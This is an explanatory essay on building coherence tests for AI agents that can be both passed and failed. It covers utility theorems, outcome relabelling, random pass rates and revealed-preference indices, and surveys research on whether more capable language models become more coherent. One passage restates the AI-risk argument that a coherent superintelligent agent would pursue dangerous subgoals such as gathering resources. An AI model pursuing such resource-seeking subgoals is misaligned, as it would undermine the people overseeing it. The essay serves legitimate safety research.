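# How to design coherence tests for AI agents that can be both passed and failed

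## What coherence tests measure and how they come to measure nothing

A coherence test checks whether an agent's choices, stated probabilities or actions fit together as if they served one set of goals and beliefs. The agent can be a person, an animal or a firm, but here it is mostly a language model that answers questions or acts through software tools. Psychologists have run such tests on people since the 1960s. AI researchers adopted them partly because a system that steadily pursues one wrong goal poses a different danger from a system that works against itself. But the tests are easy to build badly. Some designs pass every possible agent or fail every existing one, so a tester learns nothing about the agent from the result.

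### Preference, utility and the theorems that connect them

The vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. An agent prefers one option to another when it considers the first more desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), economists often equate preference with choice itself, while most philosophers treat it as a judgment that explains the choice. An agent's preferences are complete if it can compare any two options. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

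A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent picks the available option with the highest number. If the traveller ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 7 and 0, because only their order matters. The distances between the numbers also matter once the options include gambles. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, and the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

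A representation theorem states which preferences a utility function can describe. For a finite list of options without gambles, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. A diner who can rank every dish on a menu can give higher numbers to the dishes she prefers, but no numbering works if she prefers soup to salad, salad to pie and pie to soup, because soup would need a higher number than itself. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the result to gambles by adding two more conditions. One of them, independence, requires the agent to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them.

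In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described a well-known way that people break that condition. Many would take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet when offered a 33% chance of $2,500 or a 34% chance of $2,400, the same people choose the 33% chance. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse. No expected-utility function fits both choices, even though the preferences are not circular. Coherence means that an agent's choices or stated probabilities fit one utility function, one set of beliefs, or both, so each test has to state which it measures.

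### How every agent can pass

The theorems start from a list of options and leave open what belongs on it. A tester who also leaves it open gets an empty test. Picture a creature that lies on the ground and twitches, first left, then right, then right again. Two possible twitches at each of three moments make eight possible histories. Now give the history left-right-right a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0. The creature did the one thing that earns 1, so it maximised its utility perfectly. In general, for any observed history h*, let

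U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

If preferences can be over complete histories of the world, behaviour of any kind and length counts as coherent, including the behaviour that coherence tests are meant to catch. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person will pay a cent to swap an apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. The trader has wasted three cents, unless they wanted exactly that series of swaps. The coherence theorems can't rule out that preference, because circular preferences show up only when the same options recur in several choices. A complete history of the world happens only once, so no second observation can conflict with it.

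Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based a 2018 post on this construction, which others had noticed before. The post criticises an argument that Shah restates in the discussion under Grace's reply to the post. According to that argument, a superintelligent agent will be rational, so its choices will satisfy the axioms, so it will maximise expected utility, and therefore it will pursue the dangerous subgoals, such as gathering resources, that serve almost any goal. The last step does not follow from the mathematics, because the twitching creature also maximises expected utility and threatens nobody. The argument works only if we separately assume that the agent cares about outcomes.

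Katja Grace replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), accepting the construction but disputing what people conclude from it. Grace argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, if it makes some behaviours more likely than others. Behaviour that fits some utility function may also still come from conflicting preferences within the agent. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than $5 bought at the start. Some utility function fits this sequence. But if the program wants its user to have money and gym access, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to reform. Its makers have the same reason to fix it, and competitors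 that waste less have an advantage over it. Grace expects such reform to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that sometimes pushes for a result and sometimes against it changes the world less than one that pushes consistently in one direction.

Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, an agent would reform itself only if it could detect the inconsistency, stood to lose enough to bother, treated the loss as a reason to change, and could alter its own preferences. Shah largely accepted the argument for agents that already have goals in some weak sense, but still objected to the step from "intelligent" to "has goals". Another commenter, Richard Ngo, was less satisfied, and compared utility to a video game character's health points, which work well inside the game but have no agreed counterpart in a real body. Grace's argument depends on inner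 preferences, which nobody has defined except by looking at behaviour again.

Ngo's objection matters most for someone who has to build a test. Grace gives a good reason to care whether agents are coherent, but a tester can observe only an agent's choices and answers, and any set of these fits some utility function. To make failure possible, the tester must decide beforehand which differences between outcomes count.

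A simpler way to make a test that cannot be failed is to reward sameness. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts and not from a consistent mistake. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question never varies, so its error-incoherence is zero. The critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. The measure can still be useful for describing how a competent model fails, but a low score does not show that a model has goals.

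### How every agent can fail

Now take the opposite case, an agent with firm preferences that slips on 2% of its answers. A tester shows it 300 sets of three options and asks about each pair within a set, 900 questions in all. Say the agent's true order in a set is A over B over C. Its answers form a circle if it slips on A against C alone, or if it slips on both of the other pairs and gets A against C right. With a slip rate of e, the probability is

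e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e),

which is 1.96% for e = 0.02. The chance of getting through all 300 sets without a single circle is 0.9804³⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. Even an agent that slips on only 1% of its answers gets through about one time in twenty. If the rule is "no circles allowed", this agent fails, and so does an agent that tosses a coin for every answer. Yet their answers look nothing alike: the coin-tosser produces circles in a quarter of the sets, the firm agent in a fiftieth.

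A similar problem arose in research on people. For *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a team led by Tobias Kalenscher had 30 participants choose between gambles, with 10 pairs shown 20 times each. Eighteen participants scored above the cutoff on an index of intransitivity. In a commentary on that paper, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalyzed the same 200 answers per person with statistical models that allow for error or for shifting preferences. Models that permit circular preferences fitted best for only 7 of the 30 participants. Transitive models fitted best for 14, and the evidence was inconclusive for the other 9. Of the 18 people the index had classified as intransitive, the new analysis confirmed the classification for 6, reversed it for 3 and was inconclusive for 9. A higher score on the index also did not always mean stronger evidence of intransitivity.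 One participant just above the cutoff showed very strong evidence against transitivity, while another with a much higher score fitted a transitive model well.

Circular preferences can be systematic rather than noise. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people five gambles that ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Tversky reported that a good number of them preferred each gamble to the next one down the list, for its slightly larger prize, but preferred the last to the first because its odds were so much better. Random slips would not produce that pattern so regularly. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports a continuing controversy over how much evidence supports truly intransitive preferences in people.

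Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied strict scoring to language models in *Incoherent Values?*. They made seven versions of a statement, from least to most attractive, and compared each with the same rival statement. A model passes if its rate of choosing the statement never falls from one version to the next. In their example, a dip from 0.50 to 0.48 fails the whole series. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05, more than that dip. They call the rule "deliberately unforgiving" and rightly report gentler measures of trend beside it.

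### What a useful test needs

Before running a test, a tester should be able to describe a pattern of answers that would fail and one that would pass, and an agent that makes occasional mistakes must be able to pass. The test must also have a score that distinguishes agents between those two patterns. In the example of the 300 sets, that score is the share of circles, which is about 2% for the firm agent and 25% for the coin-tosser. An agent with firm views on some matters and none on others can score in between.

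Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found such a spread in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They asked each model 175 short, clear questions, 20 times each, and used another model to sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfect. Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had further trained on narrow material, such as insecure computer code, did much worse. When asked who it was, the insecure-code version gave five incompatible identities over 20 attempts. A test that required perfection would have failed every commercial model too, because each kept to one position on only 71% to 94% of the questions.

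For this test, Graham and colleagues deliberately chose questions where ambiguous wording or indifference could not easily explain a contradiction. A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one, and they acknowledge that they have not proved the commercial models coherent.

### Why the question is open now

Researchers disagree about whether language models become more coherent as they become more capable, and part of the disagreement is about the tests. One view is that they do. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes. The probability of a circular preference (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fell below 1% in the largest models, and a fitted utility function predicted choices more accurately as models grew. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found the same trend across 20 models from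 ten providers, using tests in which the models had to carry out the tasks they picked. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) adds that developers now train for consistency directly, for instance by teaching a model to behave the same when only an irrelevant cue in the prompt changes.

The other view is that incoherence persists or even grows as AI systems become more capable. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked a small group of researchers to rank 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models. Some researchers ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence, and the entities judged more intelligent were judged less coherent. The researchers ranking coherence disagreed widely, so this result is weak by itself. Hägele and colleagues later measured models directly and found that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors varied between attempts. Size had mixed effects: in one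 model family, larger models erred more consistently on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistently on the hardest. Graham and colleagues dispute this interpretation and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data. Ajayi and colleagues found that coherence did not rise with size either. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini passed 74.3% of their series and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. Reasoning did help, and raised the smallest model's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%.

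These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. A model could rank holidays without any cyclic preferences and still fail a hard programming task in a new way on every attempt. But each side also relies on a measure with a known weakness. Ajayi and colleagues repeat a common complaint among philosophers, that a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices is easy to find, and their own strict rule can fail a model over one answer. Whatever the models are like, a test that nearly all of them pass will seem to show incoherence disappearing, and one that nearly all of them fail will seem to show it lasting. Only a test that models can both pass and fail can distinguish the two views. The answer also matters for safety. Sohl-Dickstein, who expects the incoherence to continue, names intelligence and coherence rising together as a warning sign.

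There are three remedies. The first is to restrict the outcomes by listing in advance what the agent's utility may depend on. An agent that trades away an apple and ends up with an apple again, three cents poorer, then counts as having made a loss. The second is to fix the framings by holding the wording, order, role and context of each choice steady, or changing them one at a time, so that the tester knows what caused a changed answer. The third is to test for exploitability by looking for trades or bets that the agent would accept and that guarantee it a loss. The size of that loss then measures the inconsistency.

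## Deciding which outcomes count as the same

An agent's choices form a circle only if the A in one question is the same outcome as the A in another. The tester has to decide which outcomes count as the same before anything else, because every later score depends on that decision.

### How relabelling removes a violation

Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, a circle that no utility function fits. Now describe each option together with its rival. The agent has chosen

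- A-against-B over B-against-A,
- B-against-C over C-against-B, and
- C-against-A over A-against-C.

There are now six outcomes, and each occurs in only one question. If the three chosen outcomes have a utility of 1 and the other three have a utility of 0, the agent has maximised its utility every time. Three questions of this kind have eight possible patterns of answers. Two of those are circular under the original labels, but all eight are consistent with maximising utility under the new ones. Asking each question twice would give the agent a chance to contradict itself, unless the tester also adds "the first time" and "the second time" to the labels. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, show more generally that no choices can violate the standard consistency conditions once the whole menu is part of each option's description.

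Sometimes, though, relabelling is right. Grace mentions a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come back. Suppose each flight costs $200. If an outcome is a place and a bank balance, the traveller goes from (home, $1,000) to (Paris, $800) to (home, $600), and could have kept the $400 by staying home. If an outcome also includes whether the traveller has seen Paris, the last one becomes (home, $600, has seen Paris), which a sensible person might well prefer to staying home with $1,000. Formally, this is the same relabelling that excused the circle. It is more convincing only because people plainly do care about seeing Paris.

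Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe an approach between the two extremes, in which the theorist states which menus leave an option the same and which turn it into a different option. One of their examples, borrowed from the economist Amartya Sen, is a party guest who takes a pear when the tray holds several pears and one apple, but would take an apple if there were two. If only the type of fruit matters, these choices are inconsistent, because a second apple should not make apples better than pears. But the guest thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind. If the theorist splits "apple" into "the last apple" and "an apple that leaves another", the guest consistently ranks an apple that leaves another above a pear, and a pear above the last apple. The guest can still fail this test, for instance by switching fruit when the only change is from six pears to seven.

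Splitting outcomes more finely can make the test easier to pass by removing violations, but it can never add any. If a utility function fits the choices under the coarse list, it still fits after the split, because the tester can give each finer version of an outcome the same utility as the original.

### Broome on differences that justify a preference

The philosopher John Broome wanted a rule for when people may draw such distinctions. His example, retold in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018), is a man called Maurice, who would rather stay home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay home. Maurice explains that staying home looks cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. If "home" is split into two outcomes, his circular preferences become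 a ranking from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

Broome used the case to argue against a view he calls moderate Humeanism, after David Hume. According to *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), moderate Humeans believe that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are, such as circular ones. Broome objects that if people may distinguish outcomes however they like, they can excuse every combination, and the moderate view no longer rules anything out. One remedy he suggests is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Another is to allow the distinction but require the agent to be indifferent unless the difference justifies a preference. If looking cowardly is a bad reason, Maurice's preferences are still circular under either remedy, because the two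 versions of "home" are the same outcome under the first and he must be indifferent between them under the second.

A tester can easily apply this rule to a distinction such as "offered on a Tuesday". Maurice's case is harder, because somebody has to judge whether fear of looking cowardly is a good reason. The difficulty is worse with AI agents, because an agent that steadily pursued a goal no human would think reasonable could fail a test built on Broome's rule, even though a safety researcher would particularly want to know that it was coherent.

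Mamou replies that choosing the description was never part of decision theory. The theory applies to preferences over outcomes that have already been described, on the assumption that the description contains everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are intransitive under the list with three outcomes and transitive under the list with four, and he can't claim that both lists are complete. Transitivity therefore still rules out holding these preferences while treating the three-outcome list as complete. This defence of the theory works, but it doesn't solve the tester's problem, because Mamou calls for a separate theory of how to describe choices and does not supply one.

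Another philosopher, Dreier, proposed asking Maurice whether he would rather stay home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering. If he would, the context matters to him, and he is entitled to the distinction. Nobody can offer him that choice in practice, but a tester can easily put it to a language model as a hypothetical question. Mamou objects that the answer proves little. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices but does so because she feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed home. Dreier's question about staying home would miss this, because for her the option that changes with the alternative is Rome. A tester would have to ask about every option in every context, and even then an agent might give a reason that had played no part in its choice. The answers are still evidence for a distinction, and a tester should collect them before the main test.

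### Sen on facts from outside the choices

Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further than Broome and called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". Sen argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Besides the fruit tray, he gives the example, retold by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, of a woman who accepts an invitation to coffee from a man she has just met. If he had offered coffee or marijuana, she would have gone home. Adding an option she does not want reverses her choice between the other two, but this is not inconsistent, because she learns something about the man from the second offer. AI agents can learn from menus in the same way. If one of the options is "delete the logs", an agent may reasonably become more suspicious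 of the user who wrote the list.

Bossert and Suzumura tried to reconcile Sen's examples with the formal theory. They remove the options that a social norm forbids, then test the choices from what is left. This removes the last apple from the guest's options, so the inconsistency disappears. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms, as a guest might who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years. More importantly, they object that the theorist has to know the norm before removing anything, which was Sen's point.

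Bhattacharyya and colleagues keep a weaker claim, which is enough to build a test on. A violation shows only that the agent is incoherent if the outcome list is a correct and complete account of what it cares about. Testers of AI agents have an advantage over economists because they can often set the agent's goal. If the agent is told to buy printer paper at the lowest total cost, the list needs only the paper and the cost. An agent that chooses inconsistently by that list either is incoherent or has brought in some other aim. The test can't distinguish the two, but either finding is useful.

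### Four ways to restrict the outcomes

AI researchers have disagreed most about how much of the past to include in an outcome. Richard Ngo compared two answers in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). In the first, an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one moment, and a coherent agent gives each snapshot a fixed value and always takes the action with the highest expected total value from then on. In the second, an outcome is the entire course of events. Ngo's example is an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if outcomes are snapshots, but if they are entire courses of events, it may simply like round trips. No behaviour can fail a coherence test that uses the second definition.

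Ngo goes on to argue that even when outcomes are snapshots, a tester can find a violation only by ignoring some details. The agent that returns to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the journey, so it is not in the same snapshot as before. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later has also faced two different choices, because the second time they remember refusing. No theorem determines which of these details to ignore. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor guide to real behaviour and preferred the openly subjective idea of goal-directedness. He later lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by the broad argument. A tester can still write the list of outcomes by choosing which details to ignore and saying so in advance.

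Four kinds of restriction are available, and each has its own false alarms:

| What utility may depend on | What becomes a violation | Legitimate preferences wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| The final state | Ending at A from one start and B from another, with both in reach each time | Keeping promises, fair procedures, leaving things alone |
| Resources | Ending with less money, time or computing power than another available plan would leave | Paying for variety, or for anything else that is not a resource |
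| A short list of features, written in advance | A circle among outcomes described by those features | Whatever the list omits |
| Any history, with a penalty for complexity | Behaviour that fits only a long, made-to-measure goal | Commitments with many detailed exceptions |

John Wentworth and David Lorell prove in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that an agent can fail a coherence test in which its goal depends only on the final state. Suppose an agent can move to any of three rooms at each step but always stays where it starts. It stays in A when it could have reached B, so A must be at least as good as B, and the reverse holds when it starts in B. The same goes for every pair, so the behaviour is optimal only if the agent doesn't care where it ends up. The tester has to exclude such total indifference, because it would make any behaviour optimal. The result also disappears if the goal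 may reward individual steps, because some goal would then reward whatever the agent did. Finally, the agent must be able to reach the same final state by more than one route. If each route leads to a different final state, any path can be explained as a preference for the state it led to.

The false alarms are easy to construct. A night cleaner told to leave every room as they found it behaves just like the agent that stays put. A courier who takes a parcel to A after promising A, and to B after promising B, looks inconsistent if the final state records only where the parcel is. Fair procedures can cause false alarms too. A parent with one sweet and two children may be equally happy for either child to have it, so each outcome has a utility of 1. Tossing a coin then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, no better than handing the sweet to either child. A parent who would pay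 a penny for the toss therefore counts as incoherent, unless the outcome includes how the child got the sweet.

A test that counts only resources is even stricter. It suits agents whose job is to earn or save, but other agents would fail it for ordinary spending. A diner who pays $1 to swap soup for pie today and $1 to swap pie for soup tomorrow would fail, even though the $2 bought them the lunches they wanted.

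A short list of features can allow for all these cases, with entries such as "repeats yesterday's lunch", "breaks a promise" or "decided by a fair draw". But such lists tend to grow. Three yes-or-no features make 8 possible outcomes, and ten make 1,024. A test of 300 questions with two options each has 600 places for an outcome to appear, so each of the 8 would appear 75 times on average, but each of the 1,024 less than once. Choices between outcomes that never recur can't conflict, so a long enough list again makes the test impossible to fail.

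A penalty for complexity allows any goal, even twitching in one exact sequence, as long as the goal has a short description. If an agent twitches left or right at random 100 times, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but fewer than 2²⁰ goals can be written in under 20 bits. If each goal fits one sequence, the chance that any of these short goals fits the agent's twitches is below 2⁻⁸⁰. Random twitching therefore almost certainly fails, while a steady left-right-left-right passes. But "keep going round in a circle" is also a short goal, so Ngo's traveller passes too. The length of a goal also depends on the language the tester writes it in.

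### Comparing sampled goals with sampled policies

A statistical method avoids fixing one utility function or looking for a single decisive violation. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a 2024 project that Ngo mentored, asks how much likelier a behaviour is if it comes from a goal than if it comes from nowhere in particular. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The coherence of a policy π is

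C(π) = P(π | draw a goal at random, then draw a policy that is optimal for it) / P(π | draw a policy at random).

A score of 1 means that the behaviour is no evidence either way. Higher scores favour a goal, and lower ones favour chance.

In an example with two rooms, X and Y, the agent can stay or switch in each room. This gives four policies, each with a probability of 1/4 in a random draw. A goal assigns a random value to being in each room. X has the higher value in half of these goals, and the best policy is then to stay in X and leave Y. In the other half, the best policy is to stay in Y and leave X. Each of these two policies scores (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. "Always stay" and "always switch" are never optimal, so they score 0.

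If the random values are attached to moves instead, going from X to Y can be worth something in itself. For an agent that values later rewards almost as much as present ones, "always switch" is then optimal when the average value of the two switching moves is higher than the value of staying in either room. With four independent, uniformly drawn values, this happens with probability 7/24. The score of "always switch" therefore rises from 0 to (7/24)/(1/4), or about 1.17, even though the behaviour is the same. The tester still has to decide what goals may be about, and here does so by choosing the distribution.

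In larger environments, any particular policy is optimal for so few random goals that counting them directly is impractical. The project instead mixed equal numbers of goal-based and random policies and trained a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from a goal, then by Bayes' theorem the policy's coherence is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. The project generated 10,000 small environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions, and therefore 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible policies. Its goals were often sparse, with random rewards on only some of the moves. The most useful feature for the classifier was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by the number of onward routes from the states it visited, and then the time it took to settle into a loop. A neural network did not do significantly better than a simple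 logistic regression.

The method gives a graded score, and to handle imperfect agents, the project suggests also sampling policies that earn only part of the best possible reward. But the method remains impractical for most real AI systems. A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, applied it to simple agents in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. The classifiers' results matched the researchers' intuitions about which new policies were coherent. This is encouraging, but people also rely on intuition when they write an outcome list.

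### Writing the list and reporting the result

For most tests of language models today, a short list of features is the practical way to decide which outcomes count as the same. The tester should write and date the list before seeing any of the agent's answers. For an agent that shops online, the list might contain the product, the total price and the delivery day. Everything else then counts as irrelevant, including the order of the offers and the name of the seller.

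Next, the tester invents a violation and asks a colleague who did not write the list to find a sensible reason for it. For example, if the agent preferred seller A to B, B to C and C to A at identical prices, the colleague might suggest that the agent had already agreed to buy from C. If the tester accepts this reason, they add "breaks an agreement" to a second, finer list. Neither list changes after the real answers arrive. Anyone may still propose new explanations, but these are hypotheses for another test and do not change the score of this one.

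Finally, the tester reports the results under both lists. Say the agent answers questions about 300 sets of three offers and produces 45 circles under the coarse list but only 12 under the finer list. The finer list makes some circles impossible, so the drop alone doesn't show that agreements explain the other 33. Suppose that in 200 of the sets, some offer would break an agreement in one question and not in another. Those sets contained 33 of the 45 circles, a rate of 16.5%. The other 100 sets, where agreements could make no difference, contained 12, a rate of 12%. These rates are close, so agreements explain little. If the 200 sets had contained 43 circles and the other 100 only 2, agreements would have explained nearly all the circles.

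## Working out how often a random chooser would pass

An outcome list makes it possible for an agent to fail, but an agent with no preferences might still pass most of the time. The random pass rate is the probability that an agent choosing at random would pass, and the tester can calculate it before running any models. If the rate is 75%, a pass is weak evidence of coherence, because most random sets of answers also pass. Luck is a poor explanation for a pass when the rate is 0.1%.

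### Choices between pairs

Suppose an agent answers one question about every pair of n options. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a coin-tosser can answer in 2^(n(n−1)/2) equally likely ways. Only n! of these put the options in a consistent order, one for each possible ranking. The random pass rate is therefore

n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2).

With three options it is 6/8, or 75%. With five it is 120/1,024, about 12%, and with seven it is 5,040/2,097,152, or 0.24%.

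A longer test stops the coin-tosser, but it also stops agents with real preferences. An agent with a firm ranking that slips on 5% of its answers gets through the 21 pairs of seven options without a slip only 34% of the time (0.95²¹), and through the 45 pairs of ten options 10% of the time. It passes somewhat more often than that, because some slips produce another consistent ranking. If the agent puts its third favourite above its second and makes no other mistake, its answers still form a ranking, though the wrong one. The full probability of passing is a sum over all possible rankings,

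P(pass) = Σ eᵏ(1 − e)ᵐ⁻ᵏ,

where e is the slip rate, m is the number of pairs and k is the number of pairs on which a ranking disagrees with the agent's true one.

| Options | Questions | Coin-tosser passes | Firm agent makes no slip | Firm agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% | 60% | 74% |
| 7 | 21 | 0.24% | 34% | 47% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00001% | 10% | 16% |

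A longer test is harder to pass by chance but easier to fail because of occasional slips. With a pass-or-fail rule and this slip rate, the gap between the two agents' pass rates is largest with five options, at 62 percentage points, and is only 16 points with ten.

A graded score separates the two agents better. Seven options contain 35 triples, and the coin-tosser makes a circle in a quarter of them, or 8.75 on average. The firm agent makes a circle in 4.75% of them, or about 1.7 on average. If the tester passes any agent with at most four circles, the coin-tosser passes 7% of the time and the firm agent more than 84% of the time, a wider gap than in any row of the table.

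Counting circles gives some slips more weight than others. If the agent wrongly picks its worst option over its best, it makes five circles, one with each option in between, while a slip between neighbours in the ranking makes none. A tester who wants every slip to count about equally can instead count the fewest answers that would have to change for all the answers to fit a ranking. But choosing the worst option over the best is arguably the more serious confusion, so the tester may want the uneven weighting.

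### Choices from budgets

A question about a pair compares only two things. Economists learn more from each answer by giving the agent some money and a list of prices and letting it decide how much of each good to buy. They then treat the combination it chooses as at least as good, for the agent, as any other it could have afforded.

Say an agent has $12 to spend on rice and beans on each of two days. On Monday rice costs $3 a kilo and beans cost $4, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. The agent buys 3 kilos of beans on Monday and 3 kilos of rice on Tuesday, spending all $12 each day. Each day it turned down the food it chose on the other day, which would have cost $9 and left it with $3.

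The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids this. If an agent's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that bundle X is at least as good as bundle Y, the agent must never buy Y when X costs strictly less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits all of them (Afriat's theorem). Requiring utility to rise in this way rules out total indifference, which would be consistent with any purchase.

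The theorem also provides a way to check. The tester looks for a utility Uₜ for each chosen bundle xₜ, and a positive value λₜ for an extra dollar on each occasion, such that

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(cost of xₛ at the prices of t − money spent at t)

for every pair of occasions s and t. In the example, this requires U(Tuesday) ≤ U(Monday) − 3λ(Monday) and U(Monday) ≤ U(Tuesday) − 3λ(Tuesday). Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday)), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

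GARP is pass-or-fail, so, like a ban on circles, it treats a small slip the same as a large one. The usual graded version is Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). The tester counts another bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of the agent's budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which no violation remains. In the example, the turned-down bundles cost $9 out of a budget of $12, so the CCEI is 0.75. Loosely, the agent wasted up to a quarter of its budget.

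The index has a weakness, because breaking a cycle's weakest link is enough to remove the whole cycle. If the agent had bought 2 kilos of rice and 1⅓ kilos of beans on Tuesday, that bundle would have cost $11.33 on Monday. The CCEI would rise to 0.94, even though Monday's beans would still have cost only $9 on Tuesday. If the agent had instead bought 1 5/7 kilos of each on Tuesday, the bundle would have cost exactly $12 on Monday, and the CCEI would be a perfect 1 although the choices would still violate GARP. Andrews (2026) proves in *Revealed Rationality* that such ties almost never happen if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the current prices and income. Money pump indices, which measure how much money a trader could extract from the agent, avoid this problem, but they can jump when a choice barely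 changes.

### The random shopper and Selten's measure

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker described consumers who choose at random from their budget lines. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, trace the modern benchmark from Becker's work to Bronars (1987), who measured how often such consumers would violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). The method is to simulate many consumers who each pick a point at random on every budget line. The random pass rate is the share of them who don't violate GARP.

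The rice and beans example is simple enough to work out by hand. The two budget lines cross at 1 5/7 kilos of each food. On Monday's line, the bundles that would have cost less than $12 on Tuesday are those with less rice than that, which make up 3/7 of the line. By symmetry, 3/7 of the bundles on Tuesday's line would have cost less than $12 on Monday. A violation requires the shopper to choose one of these bundles on each day, so its probability is 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49, and the random shopper passes 40/49 of the time, or 82%. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) uses the same figure to illustrate a test with two budgets and two goods.

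In 1991, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed measuring a theory's success as its pass rate minus the random pass rate. If 90% of agents pass a test that 82% of random shoppers pass, the score is 0.08. If 60% pass a test that almost no random shopper passes, the score is about 0.60, so the second result is much better evidence despite the lower pass rate. The 62-point gap between the firm agent and the coin-tosser at five options is also an example of Selten's measure.

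Correcting for how often a random chooser would pass can reverse a conclusion. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, gave people decisions in several parts, such as two investments whose returns would be added together. They tested whether each person considered the parts jointly, separately, or in some mixture of the two. More people passed the test for the mixture than for either pure model, but the mixture also allows more behaviour. When Ellis and Freeman assigned each person to a model using Selten's measure, which corrects for this, they assigned 73% to separate consideration, 14% to joint consideration and 5% to the mixture.

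A test that a random chooser rarely passes may still miss an agent that is only slightly incoherent. Gauthier and colleagues calculate how many observations a tester needs to detect a departure of a given size with a given probability. To use their formulas, the tester has to know how sharply the agent's choices can change when prices change, which is rarely known in advance, and they present the results mainly as theory. In practice, a tester can instead simulate agents with the smallest inconsistency worth detecting and see how many fail.

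### Why more goods make the test easier

A shopping task with thirty goods is usually a worse test than one with two, because a random chooser is more likely to pass it. When Crawford and Tian add a third good to their two-budget illustration, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP rises from 82% to about 95%. They prove that for any fixed number of budgets, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided relative prices keep varying and none becomes extreme.

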